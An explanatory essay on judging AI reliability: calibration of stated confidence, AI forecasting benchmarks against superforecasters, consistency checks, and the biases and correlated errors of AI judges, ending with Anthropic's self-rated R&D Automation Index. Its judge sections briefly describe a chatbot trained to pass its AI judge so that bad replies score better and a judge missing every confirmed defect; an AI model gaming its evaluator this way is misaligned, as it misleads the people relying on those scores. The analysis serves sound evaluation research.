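The easiest way to improve calibration is to change how the prompt asks for confidence. When Meyer and colleagues reworded that request while keeping the answers fixed, the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of answers crossed 80%, enough to change the decision of a user who acts only above that level. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), prompts that define what each range of numbers means lowered the calibration error of every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested. These prompts tended to reduce accuracy somewhat in models from before 2025, but not in later flagship models.

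In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to rate their answers to 38 tasks for confidence and six other qualities, including the effort a task took and the model's ability to do it. Effort and ability often predicted errors better than confidence did, and effort was most useful in tasks that needed reasoning. The best rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average. That overstates what a user would gain, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. The best rating also varied with the type of task, so a user with a new type of question would not know which to choose.

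A more thorough remedy is to reward good confidence in training. RLCR, the method described earlier, does this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the point for a right answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected reward is

p − [ p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² ] = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is smallest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher by finding the answer most likely to be right. When p is 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 99% scores 0.21.

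Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and four other methods that reward confidence as well as correctness. They tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. They also tried each method with a preparatory stage of their own, CalibSFT.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | ECE with CalibSFT first, mathematics | ECE with CalibSFT first, other questions |
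|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

RLCR cut calibration error by more than half on mathematics but only by a third on other questions. C3RL brought no improvement outside mathematics. RLCR's gains in discrimination carried over even less than its gains in calibration. AUROC did not improve during RLCR training, but on the final mathematics tests it was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. On the other questions it was 0.69, compared with 0.66.

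CalibSFT helps because it first teaches the model to use the whole scale. The researchers sample 50 answers to each training question and set each answer's target halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, which averages to the true 60%. They then train on equal numbers of answers at each target value. This narrowed the gap between familiar and new kinds of question, but the average error on new kinds was still large, at 17 to 19 points.

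A developer who can't retrain a model can use questions with known answers to replace each stated confidence level with the observed share of right answers at that level. Temperature scaling makes a similar correction by adjusting a single constant. If a correction keeps the confidence levels in the same order, it leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

Such a correction also fails easily when the questions change. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of about 83% on both general yes-or-no questions and science trivia, but it got 86% of the general questions right and 98% of the trivia. GPT-4o's stated confidence would have to come down by about 50 points on the logic puzzles and go up by about 14 on the reading questions. A single table of corrections can do both only if it accounts for the kind of question.

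Cacioli used labelled data to retrain Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The preregistered version failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from. A second attempt, which was not preregistered, included those questions. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, and the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. When it stated 95%, it was right 77% of the time, so it was overconfident, but a stated 95% still had a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

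Developers with access to a model's activations can read an internal signal of its confidence instead of relying on the number it states. P(IK) was an early version of this, and it generalized only partly to other kinds of questions. When Kadavath and colleagues trained it only on trivia, it still distinguished arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions that the model could answer from those it could not, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated.

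Miao and Ungar also used the probe's estimate to correct the model's stated confidence. They found a direction in the activations that raises or lowers stated confidence and, for each question, shifted the activations along it until the stated confidence matched the probe's estimate. The ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 7B. A developer could also display the probe's estimate directly. The direction they found on mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and general-knowledge questions, though only slightly in Qwen2.5 7B. But they measured the improvement in calibration only on mathematics. Changing stated confidence on other kinds of question is useful only if the probe's estimate is still accurate there, which they did not test.

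## Forecasts of future events

Nobody can check an AI system's forecast when the system makes it. The outcome can't be in the model's training text, and the people who wrote the question don't know it either. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare the forecast with it, usually using a Brier score. This makes forecasting one of the cleanest tests of AI judgements about the world. The test needs many questions, though, because a system that gives 90% to an event that then happens may have been well informed or just lucky.

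### How a system arrives at a probability

The best-scoring systems are programs that run one or more language models through a series of steps. They might be asked whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would cut its interest rate at its September 2025 meeting.

The system first searches for evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a program from the company Cassi AI that breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and recency. For the interest rate, the sub-questions might cover inflation, employment and recent speeches by the bank's officials. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues (2025) call effective search arguably the most critical part of forecasting.

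Several models, or several runs of one model, then read the evidence and each give a probability with reasons. If five runs give 84%, 88%, 90%, 91% and 95%, a simple program takes the median, 90%. Cassi's program has another language model analyse the reasoning and produce the final forecast. Combining runs cancels errors that differ between them, but not those they share. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) combined ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions. The Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 6.6% lower than for a single run.

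Some systems also recalibrate the result against their past record. If their forecasts have been too cautious, they can raise the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 90% (odds of 9:1) becomes 96% (27:1). The Federal Reserve did cut the rate, so the recalibrated forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0013 and the original gets 0.01. Without a cut, the scores would have been 0.93 and 0.81. A similar method made the forecasts of Yuan and colleagues 1.7% worse.

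The five runs are invented, but the *Financial Times* tested a real system on the bank's decisions. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions), summarises the test in *Not So Fast* (2026). Before the September meeting, the AI system's probability of a rate cut dipped below 90%, the betting market's was in the low 90s, and the superforecasters' stayed at 100%. Good Judgment presents this as a success for the superforecasters. But forecasting 100% instead of 90% gains 0.01 if the event happens and loses 0.19 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the real chance is above 95%. A single rate cut can't show that the chance was that high.

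### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main public comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ForecastBench*. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their forecasts, so the answers can't leak into the test. A new system enters the main ranking after 50 days, by which time some of its questions have resolved.

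Superforecasters and members of the public made the human forecasts in July 2024, when they answered 200 questions. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error on the same question. Since March 2026 they have converted the results to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50.

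| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Brier score, all questions | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 (best system) |
| July 2026 | Brier Index, all questions | 69.3 | 67.7 (Foresight-v3, ranked fourth) |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 (Cassi) |

The 2025 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), which also reports that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year as language models overtook it. The April figures are from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), and the July figures are from Lightning Rod, the company that makes Foresight-v3. The August figures are from Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published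 code. It explains that the superforecasters' score fell, although they had made no new forecasts, because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are from the same date.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its tests found no significant difference in accuracy, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. This is weaker than evidence of equal accuracy, because tests on noisy data often miss real differences, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The institute says that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI, and that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time.

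Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss their forecasts do better. If so, ForecastBench understates how well the best people can forecast, but the AI systems' forecasts are no less accurate.

### Copied prices and easy questions

The prompts for market questions include the market's price. A system that just repeats that price adds nothing for someone who has already seen it. GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. According to figures from the benchmark's managers, quoted by Good Judgment, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

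Dominus calculated that in August 2026 a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on market questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. Models that the organisers ran without research tools scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50% would score.

Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 entries. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price that forecasters "were handed". They received their price ten days earlier, when it was less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077 on the due date). An entry could therefore be more accurate than the earlier price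 and still fail the test.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the later price, and each did beat it when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute chose it for its high score on what must have been many of the same questions.

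*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, finds that over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, general-purpose models added almost nothing to the market price, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. But a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the model copied it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

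Trading profits are better evidence against pure copying, because a trader who always agrees with the price has no reason to trade. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with a prediction market. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. That case drew attention because the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, whereas newspapers don't cover traders who lose similar stakes.

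Another objection is that the questions are too easy, or suit machines too well. Alur and colleagues point out that ForecastBench asks about the ratings of professional chess players, and Good Judgment complains that even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary list, so it gave much weight to Cassi's lead on market questions. But about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which implied that their outcomes were already nearly certain. Subtracting the market's error stops a forecaster from gaining much by answering easy questions, but the benchmark still doesn't measure performance on hard questions it leaves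 out.

### The Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a seasonal competition on topics such as oil prices, disease outbreaks and regulation. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, told reporters he had built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The Hindustan Times reports the places but not the number of questions or the margin, and both are needed to calculate how likely the result was by chance.

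Chance could easily have produced these places even if the AI systems had no advantage. If half of the strong entrants were AI systems exactly as good as the human ones, an AI would win half of the time, and AIs would take at least three of the top five places half of the time. The ranking also seems to change a lot between seasons. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, reports that the company's system came third in the spring. The system missed the top five in the summer. However, Liang's system was also leading a separate AI-only competition, which is evidence of skill.

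The Cup's scoring may also have favoured the AI systems. Entrants score highest by staying close to the truth for longest, and a program can revise its forecasts every day for four months, which few people have time to do. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

In another series, Metaculus tests its bots against stronger opponents. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if they are worse.

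The Cup and the professional series together support the claim that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but the results don't yet show that AI is better.

### Tests on past events

Forecasts can take months to resolve, so developers also test their systems on events that have already happened. They give the system a snapshot of older information, see what it predicts, change the program and try again. The danger is leakage, where the system has access to the outcome. The model's training data may describe the event, or a search may return an article published after it. Even an article with an early date may contain a later correction.

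As a precaution, Yuan and colleagues used only questions released after GPT-5.1's training data ended, limited searches to pages published and last updated before each question's release, and blocked prediction-market sites. They also trained a second model, which corrects the forecasts, on questions that had resolved before March 2026, and tested it on questions released from May onwards.

Such filters are only as reliable as the dates on web pages, and even a small leak matters. Suppose a system with a Brier score of 0.15 finds the answer to one question in ten and gives those answers with certainty. Its score drops to 0.135, a 10% improvement, which is larger than the 9.3% gain that Yuan and colleagues report for their method. Leaks are less of a concern for their comparison, because the uncorrected forecasts came from the same searches and would have benefited from the same leaks. A score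 on past events reported without such a comparison lacks this protection. Live tests like ForecastBench and the Cup avoid the problem, but nobody can rerun them under the original conditions.

### Questions unlike those in the record

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events, partly because large relative errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. Suppose that each of 50 unrelated disasters has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% for each and another says 0.1%. An insurer who relied on the second forecaster would charge a tenth of the right premium. Yet there is a 61% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score. Even in the long run, the second forecaster's average score is worse by only 0.00008, about 1/250 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

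Forecasts of AI progress may be a special case. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and the article counts this among their failures. But even good forecasters should be wrong about one in twenty of their 5% forecasts. Several misses about AI may also come from one mistake about its speed, repeated across related questions, though that mistake could affect the next forecast about AI too.

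Long-range forecasts are hard to test. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but most of those resolved so far covered short periods. People's forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters were about as accurate 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. Short-term results also may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity. The two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so this record gives no reason to prefer either group where they disagree about later decades.

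Some forecasting questions never resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a 7% chance, partly because the country doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so even a real reduction might be impossible to confirm. If that is still the case in 2040, no one will be able to score the forecast.

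Forecasts about causes are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A voter may want to know whether electing one party would harm the economy, but can't compare the result with what would have happened if that party had lost. A conditional forecast ("if this party wins, will there be a recession?") is easier to score, but a recession wouldn't show that the party caused it, since a bad economy might be the reason the party won. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI systems may lose about as much accuracy on causal questions in the game as they would in the real world, but nobody has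 yet shown this.

### Consistency checks

Even without an outcome, a user can check whether a system's forecasts fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list rules that probabilities must obey, including these four:

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Wins 60%, doesn't win 55% |
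| Paraphrase | The same event in other words gets the same probability | Wins 60%, comes first 50% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then A is no more probable than B | Wins by at least 5 points 50%, by at least 1 point 40% |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | A 50%, B 40%, either 80%, both 30% |

Current systems often break these rules because they usually answer each question separately. When Yuan and colleagues asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster for the probabilities of events and their opposites, the sum of each pair typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error).

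If forecasts violate the rules of probability, at least one must be wrong, but the violation doesn't show which. Suppose a system gives 40% to a win by at least one point and 50% to a win by at least five. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%. If they are 40% and 30%, it improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was exactly right. The second forecast's squared error still falls by more than the first's rises. This kind of correction never increases the total squared distance from the true probabilities, because the true probabilities obey the rules. But a user who cares about only one of the questions may get a worse answer.

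Passing every check doesn't make a forecaster accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives the candidate an 80% chance of winning by at least one point and a 60% chance of winning by at least five, while another gives 10% and 15%. Only the second forecaster is inconsistent. If the candidate loses, the consistent forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.50, and the inconsistent one has 0.016. A system that answers 50% to everything passes all four checks in the table and always scores 0.25. It would fail a check that the probabilities of three possible winners add up to 100%, because its answers would add up to 150%.

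Yuan and colleagues saw the same thing in real forecasts. In one of their comparisons, a language model without special training removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values improved the score by 2.8%. Their own method, a model trained to revise related forecasts together, improved it by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. That improvement shrank to 2.7% when they gave the model only the questions and probabilities, without the written reasoning behind each forecast.

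They also cite Paleka and colleagues' finding that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, so passing the checks is some evidence in a system's favour. It is weaker evidence if the system's developers trained it to pass. For the forecast about colds, a user could ask for the chance of halving the rate by 2035, 2040 and 2050. If the chance for 2035 were above 7%, the forecasts would be inconsistent. Even if the three figures rose in order, the 7% could still be far too high or too low.

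## AI systems that grade AI work

Most AI output, unlike a forecast, can't be checked against a later event. Someone has to read a chatbot's summary to tell whether it is fair, or its advice to tell whether it is complete, and people can read only a tiny part of what these systems write. Developers therefore leave much of the reading to AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare outputs, often those of other language models. Companies use AI judges to rank models, pick the best of several drafts and reward good answers in training, and some researchers also use them to mark mathematical proofs or decide debates. A judge's verdict is itself an unverified judgement, so its value depends on the judge's error rates.

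### Four ways to set up a judge

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot whether she can get a refund for a cancelled flight, and a developer wants to know how good the reply is.

| Set-up | What the judge reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The question and one reply | "8 out of 10" |
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two replies | "The second is better" |
| Rubric | The question, one reply and a list of criteria | "Gives the deadline for claims: yes" |
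| Reference answer | The question, one reply and a correct answer | "Matches" or "does not match" |

Single scores are easy to collect, but nothing defines what an 8 means, so scores from two judges may not be comparable. A pairwise comparison needs no scale, but the better of two replies can still give wrong advice. A rubric splits one vague question into several narrow ones, but a reply can meet every criterion and still contain a mistake that the rubric doesn't cover. A reference answer makes the judge's task easiest, because the judge only has to compare two texts, but somebody must already have the right answer.

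An AI grader's accuracy can depend heavily on how it is set up. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. That fell to three when it first solved each problem separately and then used its own solution as the reference. This method works only on problems that the grader can solve.

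### Agreement with people

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" made AI judges popular. It compared their choices with those of 58 experts, who judged replies in a set of test conversations called MT-Bench, and thousands of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' replies. The strongest judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the human experts agreed with one another.

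It is tempting to read this agreement as accuracy. If every comparison had a right answer, and if the judge and the human were equally accurate and made independent errors, their accuracy a would satisfy

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.80

which gives an accuracy of about 89%. But if the two tend to fall for the same things, such as a polished reply with a mistake in it, they can agree 80% of the time and be right much less often.

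The models of 2023 are long out of date, and developers now use judges on harder material, with mixed results. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the early studies did not establish whether smaller models, which people can run on their own computers, judge as reliably. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges of AI agents that handle customers' transactions in multi-turn conversations. Overall, the judge caught about a fifth of the defect patterns that people had found. In one case, it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. One plausible reason is that a bad transaction, unlike a bad chat reply, may be noticeable only when someone compares what the agent told the customer with what it did three turns earlier.

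Judges can still be very good at narrow tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals, used a language model to decide whether two comments on a paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones. A reported match therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 27, compared with 3 for the approving system in the earlier example.

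### Order, length, tone and self-preference

Researchers test whether an irrelevant feature affects an AI judge by changing only that feature. To test the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of similar answers with a single model and showed each pair to the judge twice, with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. Claude v1 picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. Because the answers were deliberately close in quality, these figures overstate the effect of order when one answer is clearly better. The remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of judgements.

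"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested whether AI graders favor longer answers. The test used 23 answers that contained a list, each padded by repeating the list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time. GPT-4, the best model that year, did so only 9% of the time.

The effect of a confident tone needs the same kind of test. The researcher writes one answer twice, once with "probably" and "I think" and once without, and checks whether the score changes. However, if a system hedges more often when it is wrong, the judge has a good reason to mark its hedged answers down, until a developer trains the system to sound sure of everything.

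Self-preference is the hardest to measure, because a model's own answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared models' ratings with those of human raters. GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the group concluded that it had too little data to call this a self-preference. A model may also approve its own mistakes without favouring itself. If it has learned from its training text that airlines owe no refund for a strike, it will write this in a reply and find nothing wrong with it when judging that reply.

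### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge from another company helps only if it has not learned the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. If they chose at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. The study covered more than 350 models, and on some benchmarks pairs matched 60% of the time, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

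Part of this overlap comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, but shared errors make a second judge less useful whatever their cause. The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher between accurate models. Newer judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them, and a second judge is least likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

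*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge: language models and "decision models", which are cheaper and faster. Judges of both kinds agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and both kinds tended to rate the work lower than the human raters did. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting, so passing doubtful cases from a cheap judge to an expensive one gained little. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the raters, but its data can't show which are responsible. Disagreement among the raters matters because if a human label is wrong and every judge is right, the comparison counts this as an error shared by the judges.

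How much is a panel worth, then? Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging n equally noisy measurements whose errors have a correlation r gives the same result:

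effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to 4.6 independent ones, and no panel could be equivalent to more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes a worse case, which would require an average correlation of about 0.44 under this formula.

Unanimous approval by several AI judges can be much weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose five judges each approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If all their errors are independent, unanimous approval has a likelihood ratio of 3⁵, or 243. But suppose instead that 8% of wrong answers fool every judge, and each judge independently approves 24% of the rest. Each judge still approves about 30% of wrong answers, and the correlation between two judges' errors on them is only about 0.2. But all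 five now approve about 8% of wrong answers instead of 0.2%, so the likelihood ratio of unanimous approval drops to about 7.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system looked significantly better than another until they allowed for the dependence between judges. They also found that the best voting method depends on whether most of the panel shares the errors or only a small group does.

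Researchers disagree about whether to use a panel. Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of small, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets. In the later *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the panel because the weaker judges mostly repeated one another's mistakes and outvoted it. These results are compatible because panels work better when their judges make different mistakes. But choosing the best single judge requires testing the candidates on some cases with known answers.

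### Correcting a judge with a labelled sample

A fairly small number of such cases can also correct a biased judge. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a chatbot's replies. People then label a sample of the replies as good or bad, and it turns out that the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If the true share of good replies is s, the judge's passes come from two groups:

0.70 = 0.95 × s + 0.40 × (1 − s)

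Solving for s gives

s = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.55

Suppose an AI judge passes 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. If it passes 700 out of 1,000 replies, correcting for these rates gives an estimate of about 545 good replies. The judge passed about 518 of those, along with 182 of the 455 bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It corrects the overall share of good replies but doesn't show which replies are bad. For a single reply, a pass raises the probability that it is good from about 55% to 74%.

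If people label 200 replies chosen at random, the corrected share has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of about seven. The correction is noisier because it estimates two error rates and then divides by the difference between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the people's labels and uses the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled replies only to the extent that they reduce the noise. In this example, the best such combination would have a margin of about five and a half points.

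One advantage of the older correction is that its two error rates describe the judge, so a developer can reuse them for the next chatbot without new labels, provided that the judge treats the new chatbot's good and bad replies as it treated the old one's. This assumption easily fails. For example, if the developer trains the new chatbot to pass the judge, its bad replies might pass 60% of the time instead of 40%. If the share of good replies stays at 55%, the judge now passes 79% of all replies, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 71% good replies. The developer would then announce a 16-point improvement that hadn't happened.

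The judge must also do clearly better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If it passes 72% of good replies and 68% of bad ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.04, so an error of one point in the pass rate moves the result by 25 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds that its margins of error hold only if the labelled sample is independent of the outputs under test. The labels must also be correct, because the formula counts every disagreement with them as the judge's mistake.

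The correction fails in the case from *Catching One in Five*, where the judge reported no defects although people had confirmed 23. The formula subtracts false alarms from the reported rate, so when that rate is zero, the result can only be zero or less.

Even a good judge can measure rare events poorly. The judge that compared reviewers' comments wrongly matched 3.2% of dissimilar pairs. If it matched 5% of the pairs in a large set, the corrected share would be about 2%. But the 3.2% is based on three errors among 94 pairs, and if the true error rate were 5%, the corrected share would be zero. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by recalculating their results with many simulated error rates. They also applied the measured rates to pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the labelled sample included no such pairs. They call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible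 but untested.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to show the public how far AI systems are building their own successors. One of these is the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The published estimate depends heavily on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

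The models rated internal work records, including Slack messages, on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The models rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. They rated more than 90% at AL3 or above in August, and none at AL5.

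The judge's error rate is unknown, but the February figure limits how much of that 26% could be mistakes. Almost all the work in February was below AL4, so if the judge wrongly raised some share of lower-level work to AL4, at least that share would have shown up in that month's figure. Its false-positive rate was therefore below 1% at the time. If its error rates stayed the same, correcting for them gives a true August share of 25% or more.

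The judge's error rates may well have changed. By August, about two thirds of the work was at AL3, one level below AL4 ("leads"), and a judge is most likely to go wrong on cases close to the line. If it raised 15% of the lower-level work to AL4 and recognised 80% of the real AL4 work, the true AL4 share would be about 17%. The ratings would also rise, with no change in the work, if engineers began to write "Claude did this" where they used to describe their own part.

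To measure these error rates, somebody has to rate a sample of the same work independently. The people who did the work could provide these ratings, but theirs may also be unreliable. In May, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the figures.

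Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures who does the work, not its speed or quality. If Claude took over 26% of the hours and needed no supervision, and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the AL3 work, or smaller, because people have to check Claude's output.

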